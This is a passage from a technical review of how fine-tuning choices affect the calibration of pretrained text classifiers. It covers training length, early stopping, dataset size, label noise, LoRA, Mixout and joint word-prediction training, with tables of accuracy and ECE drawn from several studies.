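These figures are much worse than the in-domain ECEs of under 3 points that Desai and Durrett measured for the same size of RoBERTa. The main differences are that they trained on at least 73,000 examples and for at most three epochs. Some of the test sets here are very small (57 texts for CB and 277 for RTE), which inflates the ECE, but chance can't account for 21 points on RTE or 14 on BoolQ, which has 3,270 test texts. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples can evidently be very overconfident even on texts from the same source as its training data.

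### Varying one factor at a time

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on how calibration changes during fine-tuning. They used the smaller RoBERTa and T5, a model from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) that reads one text and generates another. Both models classified by filling a gap with label words. The datasets were SST-2, MNLI, AG News (news articles) and Yahoo (questions and answers in ten topics). Chen and colleagues changed one factor at a time and recorded accuracy, ECE and average confidence, both overall and separately for right and wrong answers.

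As training went on, each model passed through two states. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence rose at different speeds, so the ECE fluctuated, falling when accuracy rose faster than confidence. In the over-fitted state, accuracy had levelled off but confidence kept rising, so the ECE rose too. The formula for the slope of the loss accounts for both states because confidence follows accuracy on the training texts, which can keep rising after test accuracy stops.

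The researchers varied the number of trainable parameters by freezing the pretrained weights and training either a soft prompt or an adapter. A soft prompt is a set of trainable vectors, here 1 to 50, placed before the text. Longer soft prompts raised accuracy and confidence at about the same rate, and the ECE fell. An adapter is a small network inserted into the model's layers. Larger adapters hardly raised accuracy but did raise confidence, and the ECE rose.

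These results are less contradictory than they look. A soft prompt of 50 vectors has 38,400 trainable parameters. If there are two adapters in each of RoBERTa's 12 layers, the smallest adapters tested have roughly the same number in total. The adapter experiments would then have started at about the largest soft-prompt size, which was already enough for the task. Parameter count is only a rough basis for comparison, because soft prompts may be less effective than adapters of the same size.

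**Model size.** The T5 models ranged from the small version to one with 3 billion parameters, and the RoBERTa experiments covered six sizes. ECE fell where larger models were much more accurate, as with T5 on SST-2 and MNLI. On Yahoo, accuracy plateaued while confidence kept rising with model size, and ECE rose for both T5 and RoBERTa. This may explain why Dan and Roth found no consistent effect of size in-domain.

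They also trained the RoBERTa and T5 architectures from random weights on the same datasets, along with an older kind of neural network and two simple methods based on word counts. Unlike the earlier comparisons on text, this one includes the same model designs with and without pretraining. Pretraining lowered the ECE on SST-2 and AG News, the easier datasets, and made almost no difference on MNLI and Yahoo. So pretraining seems to improve in-domain calibration, but only on some tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the lower ECE comes from better probabilities, higher accuracy, or a different degree of fit to the training data.

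### Do models learn to be calibrated?

Chen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models do not learn to become calibrated during training. They reach this conclusion because ECE rises when the models overfit and confidence in wrong predictions rises throughout training.

The rising ECE is good evidence that training for too long harms calibration. It doesn't show that fine-tuning harms calibration from the start, since ECE often falls while the model is still under-fitted. Rising confidence on wrong answers is weaker evidence, because it can happen even while a classifier stays perfectly calibrated. In a similar case from the same study, T5 had an ECE of only 1.4 points on Amazon reviews after temperature scaling, yet its average confidence on wrong answers was still 73%.

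It would be more accurate to say that models learn to be calibrated on their training texts, and that this carries over to new texts only as long as the models do about equally well on both. This is compatible with the favourable results in earlier sections. Desai and Durrett trained briefly on very large datasets, and Schwager and colleagues trained for one epoch on a hard task. Under these conditions, a large gap between training and test error is unlikely.

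Wang and colleagues found that examples a model already knows make it overconfident. Pretraining can therefore improve or worsen calibration. It makes the model more accurate on new texts, which lowers the ECE, but it also lets the model fit a small training set within a few passes. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on the causes of miscalibration mostly used networks trained from scratch, which lack this prior knowledge.

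A model can look more or less overconfident depending on how difficult the test texts are. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on DynaSent, a hard sentiment dataset, and then tested them on two easier ones. RoBERTa's average confidence was between 95% and 98% on all three, but its accuracy rose from 79% on DynaSent to 85% on Amazon reviews and 88% on a third dataset. Its ECE fell from 17.1 points to 12.5 and 9.3, so it was better calibrated out-of-domain than in-domain. T5's ECE fell on only one of the two easier datasets. Out-of-domain texts are usually harder for a model, which is probably the main reason most studies find worse calibration on them.

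Confidence also rises on texts unrelated to the task. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa's average confidence was 98% on film reviews and 96% on strings of 20 random words. A string of random words is neither a positive nor a negative review, so high confidence is harder to justify here than on the Wikipedia text where He and colleagues also saw it. Fine-tuning on Yahoo had a milder effect, with average confidence of 90% on Yahoo texts and 78% on random words. Yahoo is a harder dataset with ten classes, so training on it did less to push the model towards high confidence on every input.

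### When to stop training

Early stopping ends training, or returns to an earlier version of the model, when the model's score on a validation set stops improving. Its effect on calibration depends on which score is used. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so stopping on accuracy doesn't limit overconfidence. Log loss penalises confident errors, so stopping on it tends to give an earlier epoch.

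Suppose a classifier has the following results on a validation set, with the same confidence in every answer:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 89% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Epoch 6 | 90% | 0.98 | 8 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Early stopping on accuracy keeps epoch 6, which has an ECE of 8 points, while early stopping on log loss keeps epoch 2, which is well calibrated but slightly less accurate. Keeping epoch 6 and correcting its confidence afterwards gives the lowest loss.

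Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, recommend this third option. They divide the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best adjustment of the output. When they tracked both errors during training, for example with an image network on CIFAR-10, the two reached their lowest points at different times, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimised neither. They therefore choose the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling and keep the scaled version. This gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data. They also proved, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that the two errors are lowest at different strengths of regularisation.

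Their method needs enough validation texts to fit a temperature and compare epochs. This is a drawback when labels are scarce, although the temperature is only one number to fit. Tomihari and Sato had just 25 validation texts for CB, so a single confident mistake could change which epoch had the lowest loss.

There is little direct evidence on how much the stopping rule matters for fine-tuned text classifiers. Tomihari and Sato trained for ten epochs and kept the version with the best validation performance, probably meaning accuracy, which may have contributed to their high ECEs. They did not try stopping on log loss. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that stopping near the end of the under-fitted state would help, since later training adds confidence without adding accuracy. A useful experiment would save the model after every epoch of the same runs and compare the ECEs of the versions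 chosen by each stopping rule.

### Learning rate and gradual unfreezing

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. For the linear classifier that Soudry and colleagues studied, the margin on the hardest training examples eventually depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, at least under an extra condition on the data. Halving the rate then doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same confidence. This suggests that a low learning rate protects calibration mainly when the number of epochs is fixed and small.

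In a pretrained encoder, the learning rate may also affect how much the model forgets, which a theory of linear classifiers does not cover. The studies described so far don't settle whether it does, or show how the learning rate alone changes the ECE of a text classifier. Xiao and colleagues chose a separate rate for each model and dataset, so their results do not isolate its effect. Prashant and colleagues varied the rate but measured the confidence that a chat model states in words on unrelated questions.

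Aggressive fine-tuning makes a model forget what it learned in pretraining, while overly cautious fine-tuning is slow and leads to overfitting. To avoid both problems, Howard and Ruder proposed a more elaborate schedule in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018). Their method, gradual unfreezing, starts by training only the last layer and then adds the layers below it one at a time. They combined it with learning rates that differ between layers and that rise and then fall during training.

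Gradual unfreezing later became less attractive for ordinary fine-tuning. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* reports that it made T5 slightly worse on all the tasks tested, though it sped up training somewhat. Researchers still use it to study how models perform on data unlike their training data, as in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), which unfreezes blocks of layers early in training.

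The argument for gradual unfreezing is that it improves accuracy, and there is no evidence on how it affects calibration. In theory, it could improve calibration on out-of-domain text if it preserves features that distinguish different kinds of text. It is less likely to improve in-domain calibration if training continues until the model has fitted every example, because larger logits then reduce the loss whatever order the layers were trained in.

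### Training the classification layer first

A simpler schedule, meant to protect the pretrained features, has only two stages. The first trains the new layer on the frozen encoder (linear probing), and the second fine-tunes the whole model. In ordinary fine-tuning, the new layer starts out random and predicts poorly, so the first updates change the encoder a lot, in directions that depend on the random weights. If the layer already works fairly well, the errors are smaller and the encoder changes less.

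Tomihari and Sato found a second reason why the encoder changes less. The first stage makes the layer's weights much larger. On RTE, their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew from about 0.8 to about 30. With large weights, a small change in a text's vector has a large effect on its logits, so the second stage can fit the data without moving the vectors far. On RTE, they moved 3.3 on average, compared with 21.2 in ordinary fine-tuning. The theory behind this explanation assumes a single epoch of fine-tuning in which the network behaves almost linearly, but the measurements come from full training runs.

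Large weights can also mean large logits and too much confidence. Dividing the layer's weights and constant terms by a number is exactly the same as temperature scaling. Tomihari and Sato therefore warn that the two-stage schedule can harm calibration, and their results support this only in part. The ECE was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on six of eight datasets, but the increase was more than one point on just three of them:

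| Dataset | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, layer first |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 13.6 | 18.9 |
| WiC | 25.9 | 29.5 |
| SST-2 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The BoolQ comparison also involves different amounts of training. Both schedules used the same learning rate and ten epochs of full fine-tuning, but the two-stage runs used batches of 8 texts instead of 32, so they made four times as many updates. The extra updates could have raised confidence even if the larger weights had no effect.

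Small weights in the last layer do not prevent overconfidence. In ordinary fine-tuning on RTE, these weights hardly grew, yet the ECE was 21 points. A logit depends on both the weights and the text's vector, and here the encoder changed instead. A fully fine-tuned model could therefore still become overconfident if only the size of the last layer's weights were limited.

The two-stage schedule might be more useful on unfamiliar texts, because it keeps the vectors closer to their pretrained values. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and tested on three other sentiment datasets. The two-stage schedule was about one point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on two of them and about equal on the third. They measured ECE only in-domain, so it is unknown whether the schedule also makes the model less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

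## Experiments that vary the number of labelled examples

Tomihari and Sato's datasets ranged from 225 to 60,614 training texts, but each was for a different task, so the differences in ECE may have little to do with size. A better test is to train the same model on different-sized subsets of one dataset and score every version on the same test texts.

The experimenter then has to decide how long to train on each subset. Suppose the full set has 3,200 texts and the model trains in batches of 32. Four passes over the full set take 400 weight updates, while four passes over a tenth of the texts take only 40. If both sets get the same number of passes, the small set may seem not to harm calibration because the model has barely trained on it. Reaching 400 updates on the small set takes 40 passes, and any harm to calibration may then come from the repetition rather than from having fewer examples.

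### A tenth of the data with the same number of passes

In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa and BERT on three datasets, using either all the training texts or 10% of them. TREC has questions in six classes, SST-2 has film reviews in two, and 20 Newsgroups has longer news texts in 20. The models trained for ten passes over the training data in batches of 16, and each figure is an average over five seeds. The ECE uses 15 equal-width bins.

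| Dataset | Training texts | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ECE | BERT accuracy | BERT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 490 | 94.0% | 4.08 | 93.4% | 4.43 |
| TREC | 4,900 | 97.4% | 2.41 | 97.2% | 2.44 |
| SST-2 | 700 | 91.2% | 7.42 | 87.5% | 9.49 |
| SST-2 | 7,000 | 94.4% | 4.13 | 91.3% | 5.19 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 910 | 76.6% | 11.37 | 73.8% | 10.90 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9,100 | 86.0% | 9.51 | 85.5% | 9.98 |

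ECE was higher with less data in all six comparisons. Log loss was higher too, for example 0.43 instead of 0.26 for RoBERTa on SST-2. A difference of 1.7 points on TREC would be weak evidence alone because the test set has only 500 questions, but the SST-2 differences are larger and come from about 1,800 test reviews.

Ten times as much data nearly halved the ECE on SST-2 but lowered it by less than 2 points on 20 Newsgroups. Both models were still badly calibrated on 20 Newsgroups with 9,100 training texts.

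It would be natural to conclude that small datasets make a model more confident, but the figures suggest otherwise. If RoBERTa was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE:

| Dataset | Mean confidence, 10% of the data | Mean confidence, all the data |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| SST-2 | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 88.0% | 95.5% |

When fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, RoBERTa was about as confident on SST-2 as with all of it, and less confident on the other two datasets. Its ECE rose because its accuracy fell by more than its confidence did. BERT showed the same pattern.

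Ten passes were probably too many for these small sets. As Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10% of the data, its log loss on the test texts fell at first and then rose. They then tried several remedies, most of which lowered the ECE at both sizes.

### From no examples to thousands

Chen and colleagues tested much smaller training sets. They trained RoBERTa and T5 on 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 examples per class (up to 8,192 on MNLI), with five runs at each size. They could start from zero because their models classify by predicting the word that stands for a label, which they can do before fine-tuning. At 1,024 examples per class, the training set has 2,048 film reviews (two classes) or 10,240 Yahoo questions (ten classes).

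As the number of examples grew, ECE moved up and down, sometimes sharply, as it did during training. The direction depended on whether accuracy or confidence was rising faster. For example, if doubling the examples raises accuracy from 60% to 72% and mean confidence from 75% to 80%, the gap between them narrows from 15 points to 8. If the next doubling raises accuracy only to 74% but confidence to 88%, the gap widens to 14 points.

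This explanation is true by definition for a classifier that is overconfident throughout, and it doesn't predict whether accuracy or confidence will rise faster on a new task. Still, it shows why a practitioner with 16 examples per class can't assume that increasing that to 32 will improve calibration.

T5's confidence dropped clearly over the first few examples, while RoBERTa's tended to rise from the start. RoBERTa was much more accurate with one, two or four examples per class, and Chen and colleagues think RoBERTa's faster adaptation partly explains the difference in confidence trends. A drop like T5's is possible only if the model is already somewhat confident before training, which a classifier with a new, random layer is not.

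*Confident in a Confidence Score* includes a similar experiment on models that generate text, with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, a fixed number of passes and three seeds. Both the number of examples and the number of passes changed the results considerably. Over ten passes, the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures only ranking and not overconfidence, dropped by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

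Someone with very few examples could also put them in a prompt without changing the model's weights. This avoids overfitting but does not guarantee good calibration. When Dhar and colleagues did this with Phi-4-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, its uncorrected ECE averaged 25.7 points with randomly chosen examples and 18.3 points with examples similar to the text being classified.

### Equal passes and equal updates in one study

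In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared both training lengths on the same subsets. Their model, Laya, is a version of ModernBERT with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message, a question and a list of possible answers, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket, and outputs a probability for each answer.

A large language model wrote the 2,818 training rows, each containing a message, a question and the intended answer, and the 1,065 test items. The topics include support requests, hardware failures, urgency and sentiment. Khan and Misri had the same model reread each message without seeing the intended answer, and dropped the row if the model chose a different one. They then fine-tuned Laya on subsets of the training rows for four passes each, in batches of 64, and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

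| Rows | Updates | Runs | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 12 | 1 | 74.3% | 6.7 |
| 281 | 16 | 1 | 74.6% | 9.6 |
| 564 | 32 | 2 | 79.8% | 4.1 |
| 987 | 56 | 1 | 82.7% | 5.2 |
| 1,413 | 80 | 2 | 84.8% | 6.2 |
| 2,108 | 120 | 1 | 87.0% | 6.1 |
| 2,818 | 160 | 4 | 86.9% | 7.0 |

Accuracy rose with more data and then levelled off, but ECE had no clear trend. The highest value, 9.6, comes from a single run, and the lowest, 4.1, is the average of two runs that scored 5.3 and 3.0. Since two runs can differ that much, most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

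Laya was overconfident by 4.8 points with 143 training rows and by 6.6 points with the full set, which was twenty times as large. Its mean confidence rose from about 79% to 94%, slightly more than its accuracy did. So with four passes over the data, the extra rows did not improve calibration.

Khan and Misri also used the same rows to train a simple classifier without pretraining, a logistic regression on short sequences of words and characters. Its ECE was 12.3 points with 143 rows and 15.9 with all of them, although by then its accuracy was 85.9%, almost as high as Laya's. A classifier with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 14.1 points on average, so it must have been underconfident on at least some items. The comparison favours the pretrained model, but only Laya's training procedure corrects the probabilities at the end.

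For the control, Khan and Misri trained on two of the small subsets again until the model had made about as many updates as it makes on the full set. That took 54 passes over the 143 rows and 20 passes over the 564. The table compares the ECEs, using the same seed throughout:

| Rows | ECE after 4 passes | ECE after about 160 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 6.7 | 20.6 |
| 564 | 5.3 | 13.1 |
| 2,818 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

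Extra passes over the same 143 rows tripled the ECE, so a shortage of examples can't by itself explain an ECE of 20.6. But the same number of updates on the full set gave an ECE of only 7.2, so the extra updates were this harmful because they repeated the same few rows.

If Laya was again overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 97% after the long run on 143 rows and about 94% after training on either 564 rows or the full set. Its accuracy was 76%, 81% and 87%, respectively. Similar amounts of training led to similar confidence, and the number of distinct rows mostly determined how closely accuracy matched that confidence.

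The additional training helped very little. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points at both sizes, and neither gain was statistically significant. At 564 rows, an ordinary four-pass run with another seed did slightly better than the 20-pass run.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a milder form of the same effect in two larger models. Between an early and a late stage of fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while its ECE rose from 2.8 points to 6.3. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and its ECE from 2.4 points to 3.1. By the end, each model's ECE was about 95% of its error rate, so each was almost certain of nearly every prediction, including its mistakes. Qwen's ECE stayed lower mainly because it made fewer mistakes.

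### How far the control can be trusted

Khan and Misri's control used one seed per size for its long runs. Having one seed is a smaller problem here than in the comparison between subset sizes, because the ECE rose by 14 and 8 points, while the two ordinary runs at 564 rows differed by only 2.3 points.

A bigger problem for applying the result to ordinary text classification is that Laya's developers had already trained it to answer questions with named options. It got 69.4% of the test items right before any fine-tuning, so twelve updates were enough to produce a usable model. The standard approach adds a new, random classification layer, which would probably still be close to guessing after twelve updates, so practitioners who use it can't choose such a short schedule.

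Laya's training procedure also uses a loss designed to improve calibration, then refits temperatures on a tenth of the rows, held back from training. With 143 rows, that is only 14. The ECEs therefore describe corrected probabilities, and the correction must be unreliable at the smallest sizes. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) gives an idea of how unreliable such fits are. It fitted confidence thresholds meant to guarantee 90% coverage in text classification, and the standard deviation of the actual coverage was 6 points with 20 held-out labels and 2 points with 200.

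Finally, the data are synthetic. Messages that a language model writes for the same answer tend to resemble each other, so the test items are probably more like the training rows than real messages would be. Khan and Misri therefore expect accuracy on real messages to be lower than their curves show. Overconfidence would probably also be greater on real messages, because a model that has fitted its training rows closely would make more mistakes there.

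### Unfamiliar texts

Every test item in that study came from the same generator as the training data. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) shows how much this can matter for Crivo, a similar family of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. On a collection of 22 datasets, 18 of which Crivo had seen in training, every version had a lower ECE than every model it was compared with, but this did not hold on the four unseen datasets. On a separate set of unseen tasks, Crivo was so overconfident that its Brier scores were no better than a uniform guess over the options would get.

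More training data might be expected to help with unfamiliar texts. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested this by taking subsets of datasets in three languages:

| Language | Task | Training sets | Unfamiliar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Identify what a voice command asks for | 10,000 to 15,000 | Commands that fit none of the classes |
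| Danish | Mark names in news sentences | 1,000 to 4,000 | Tweets |
| Finnish | Label each word's part of speech | 5,000 to 10,000 | Hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

Only the English task classifies whole texts. Even the smallest set has 1,000 sentences with every word labelled, so the study can't show what happens with a few hundred labels.

Ulmer and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of BERT, all modified to give better estimates of uncertainty, and trained several LSTMs (an older kind of network) from scratch. They used five seeds and judged the models in two main ways:

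- **Telling sources apart.** The area under the ROC curve is here the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher uncertainty than a random in-domain one.
- **Matching uncertainty to loss.** Kendall's τ compares the order of texts, or of single words, by uncertainty with their order by loss. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

For Danish, the BERT models became better at separating tweets from news with more training data. But among the tweets, uncertainty matched loss best for the models with the least training data. These results can both hold, because a model that becomes less certain about all tweets separates them better from news without its uncertainty becoming a better guide to which tweets it gets wrong.

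For whole tweets, τ was negative in two of the three BERT models. It was about −0.4 at the largest training size, so these models tended to be more certain about tweets on which their loss was higher.

The evidence that more data can worsen uncertainty estimates comes mostly from Danish, where the unfamiliar test set has only 109 tweets. In English, one BERT version got worse at both the task and estimating its uncertainty with more data, while the other models hardly changed. In Finnish, uncertainty for whole sentences matched loss about equally well at every training-set size. For single words, the match improved with more data in one BERT version.

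Ulmer and colleagues trained BERT for the same number of updates on every subset, so it went over the 1,000 Danish sentences about 88 times and the 4,000 about 22 times. On unfamiliar text, the smallest set gave the best match between uncertainty and loss, though it should have given the worst if repetition were the main problem. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning on more data makes BERT forget features that would have signalled uncertainty. He and colleagues give a similar explanation for high confidence on irrelevant text.

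Both measures depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so they don't show whether confidence on unfamiliar texts was too high. Ulmer and colleagues give calibration errors only for the largest training sets, and their ECE values look wrong. All five English models have an ECE of 77 to 78 points, although their accuracy ranges from 45% to 81%. One of them can't have an ECE that high, because it was right 79% of the time and usually put at least 95% of its probability on a single class.

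### Wrong labels and underconfidence

People with few labels often have unreliable ones too, because they rely on cheap annotation or on a language model. Khan and Misri tested the effect of label errors by replacing some labels in their full training set, but none in the test set. In most runs, they picked each replacement at random from the wrong labels. In one run, they always used the wrong label to which models trained on clean data gave the highest probability. Each row with replaced labels comes from a single run.

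| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1 |
| 20%, plausible errors | 79.4% | −7.2 | 8.9 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4 |

Laya went from overconfident to underconfident in all four runs with wrong labels. With 10% of the labels replaced, its ECE was slightly lower than with clean labels, so the ECE alone would not show the switch to underconfidence.

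Log loss explains most of this. If a fifth of the training labels are wrong at random, a model can't reliably predict the wrong ones, and log loss penalizes it heavily for being confident when the label is wrong. The model trained with 20% random errors was right on 83.5% of the clean test labels, so it would match only about 68% of labels with the same kind of errors. Its mean confidence was 71%. The model trained with 40% random errors would match about 50% of labels with errors like its own, and its mean confidence was 54%. These models were fairly well calibrated for labels like the ones they trained on, but their confidence was far too low for the correct labels.

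The refitted temperatures probably contributed, because the held-back rows contained the same share of wrong labels. Longer training might have reversed the effect. Four passes may have been too few for Laya to memorise the wrong labels, and a model that does memorise them can become confident again. Khan and Misri did not measure how well Laya fitted its training labels.

They also point out that human annotators make different mistakes, for example on texts that are hard to judge, so the results may not carry over to human labels. Their own data probably contain few errors. A language model from another family disagreed with only 3.5% of the test labels, far below the error rates in the experiment.

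### What small data does by itself

When the number of passes over the training data was the same for every dataset size, Kim and colleagues found a higher ECE on small datasets, but Khan and Misri found no clear trend. The difference probably comes from how closely each model had fitted its training data. Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa for ten passes over 490 questions in batches of 16, or about 310 updates, and by then more training was already raising its log loss on the test texts. Khan and Misri made four passes over 143 rows in batches of 64, which is only 12 updates.

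A small dataset lowers a model's accuracy on new texts and makes the training set easier to fit completely, but it does not by itself make the model overconfident. If training stops early, confidence can stay low enough to match the lower accuracy. With more training, confidence rises towards 100%, as it would on a large dataset, while accuracy stays well below that. This fits the limit on ECE that Carrell and colleagues found, since a small training set allows a large gap between training and test error.

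For in-domain texts, the number of training passes therefore matters at least as much as the number of labels. A model that can already do much of the task, as Laya could, may need only a few passes and can have an ECE of about 3 to 5 points with 564 rows. A classifier with a new layer has to train for longer before it is useful, and may be overconfident by then. Kim and colleagues' results are a better guide for such a classifier. After ten passes over 490 to 910 texts, RoBERTa's ECE was between 4 and 11 points.

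## Trials of methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state

He and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes a model overconfident by overwriting its pretrained features. If they are right, limiting how far the model moves from its pretrained state should improve its calibration. They tested this on RoBERTa with five existing methods and one of their own. Developers designed the existing methods to make training more efficient or results more accurate and stable, not to improve calibration.

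### Freezing or restraining the weights

Parameter-efficient methods leave all the pretrained weights unchanged and train a small number of new ones, along with the new classification layer. One such method inserts adapters, the small networks that Chen and colleagues also tested. An adapter reduces the vector from each part of an encoder layer to a much shorter one, then expands it again.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds a correction to some of the encoder's weight matrices. If a is the vector entering a matrix W₀, the output becomes

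h = W₀a + BAa

where W₀ stays fixed and training changes only A and B. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, so the correction has only 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. B starts at zero, which means that the model starts out exactly as pretraining left it.

Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. These vectors act like extra tokens at the start of the text.

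Pretrained weight decay lets every weight move but adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

Here w stands for the current weights and w₀ for their pretrained values, so the penalty grows with the sum of the squared changes. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls weights towards zero, which would erase some of what the model learned in pretraining.

At each training step, Mixout replaces each weight with its pretrained value with probability p. He et al. used p = 0.9, the highest value they tried, so only about a tenth of the weights kept their fine-tuned values in any one step.

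### Joint training on word prediction

A small change to the weights can have a large effect on a model's output, and a large change can have almost none. The method that He and colleagues developed therefore constrains what the model predicts, not its weights. RoBERTa continues to fill in hidden words while it learns to classify, and the two losses are added together:

L = α × L(words) + L(classes)

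The factor α sets the weight of the word task. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. One version uses the target dataset, and another uses Wikipedia text from RoBERTa's pretraining corpus. The Wikipedia version adds distillation, so the model also learns to match the probabilities that an unmodified copy of RoBERTa gives for each gap.

The training loss also includes a small penalty on the length of each text's vector. Shorter vectors tend to give smaller logits, and He and colleagues note that the effect resembles temperature scaling. Part of any improvement may therefore come from softer probabilities rather than from preserved features.

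### Results on large datasets

He and colleagues trained each model for three epochs and averaged five runs. The table shows results for models trained on Quora question pairs (QQP) and tested on other Quora pairs and on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB). Accuracy is in percent, ECE is in points, and training time is relative to full fine-tuning.

| Method | Quora accuracy | Quora ECE | Tweet accuracy | Tweet ECE | Time |
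|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.3 | 2.44 | 86.2 | 10.09 | 1 |
| Adapters | 90.2 | 1.37 | 85.6 | 9.84 | 0.6–1 |
| LoRA | 88.5 | 1.05 | 85.5 | 8.55 | 0.6–1 |
| Prefix tuning | 87.7 | 1.46 | 85.3 | 8.02 | 0.6–1 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 90.0 | 1.25 | 85.3 | 8.01 | 1 |
| Mixout | 89.8 | 1.17 | 83.7 | 5.75 | 2.4 |
| Joint training, Quora text | 90.4 | 0.57 | 86.7 | 6.49 | 2 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and distillation | 90.5 | 0.91 | 86.5 | 1.27 | 2 |

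Every method lowered the ECE on both test sets. On the Quora pairs, the methods lowered it by 1 to 2 points but also lowered accuracy, by between 0.8 percentage points (joint training) and 3.6 (prefix tuning). On the tweets, the parameter-efficient methods left most of the calibration error, while joint training with Wikipedia text removed nearly all of it without lowering accuracy.

Mixout's accuracy on tweets varied more across the five runs than full fine-tuning's, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points compared with 0.35.

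On the other two tasks, the ECEs were as follows:

| Method | SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | SWAG | SWAG → HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Pretrained weight decay | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
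| Joint training, target text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and distillation | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

On SWAG, all three parameter-efficient methods were worse calibrated in-domain than full fine-tuning. LoRA had an ECE of 5.12, compared with 1.38 for full fine-tuning, and its accuracy was also lower, at 80.0% compared with 84.0%. SWAG has 10,004 test examples, so chance can't explain differences this large. Adapters were also worse calibrated on HellaSWAG. Leaving the pretrained weights untouched therefore does not guarantee better calibration, even in-domain.

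LoRA may have been underconfident on SWAG, though this is only a guess from the ECEs. On HellaSWAG, it was about as accurate as full fine-tuning but had half the ECE, so its confidence was probably about 4 points lower. Full fine-tuning was already well calibrated on SWAG, so a similar drop there would have put LoRA's confidence below its accuracy.

### Kept features or weaker fitting

Restraining the weights also makes the training data harder to fit, and a model that fits less closely is usually less confident on all texts. That could lower the ECE even if the pretrained features did not contribute. Preserved features, by contrast, should lower confidence mainly on unfamiliar texts.

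The Quora results allow a rough check, again using accuracy plus ECE as the mean confidence of an overconfident model:

| Method | Mean confidence, Quora | Mean confidence, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| LoRA | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| Pretrained weight decay | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Mixout | 90.9% | 89.4% |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and distillation | 91.4% | 87.8% |

The fully fine-tuned model was more confident on the tweets than on the Quora pairs, although it was less accurate on the tweets. LoRA lowered confidence by 4 points on the Quora pairs and only 2 on the tweets, which looks like weaker fitting. Joint training lowered it by 2 points on the Quora pairs and more than 8 on the tweets. The jointly trained model was less confident on the tweets than on the Quora pairs, even assuming it was underconfident on the Quora pairs. Softening all the probabilities by the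 same factor would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so joint training seems to help the model recognise unfamiliar text.

The choice of text for the word task had a large effect on calibration. Without distillation, the ECE on tweets was 6.49 with Quora text and 2.86 with Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia version was also less confident on passages from books, which neither version had seen during fine-tuning, so its lower confidence was not limited to Wikipedia text.

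However, the comparison gives joint training an advantage. He and colleagues chose its settings using labelled validation data from both the in-domain and out-of-domain sources, but chose the learning rates for adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning by in-domain accuracy alone. Someone without labelled tweets couldn't tune joint training this way and might not get an ECE near 1.27.

A fairer test would tune every method on in-domain data, apply temperature scaling to each model using the same in-domain labels, and then compare the models on the unfamiliar texts. Any remaining advantage could not come from generally softer probabilities. He and colleagues reported only ECEs without temperature scaling.

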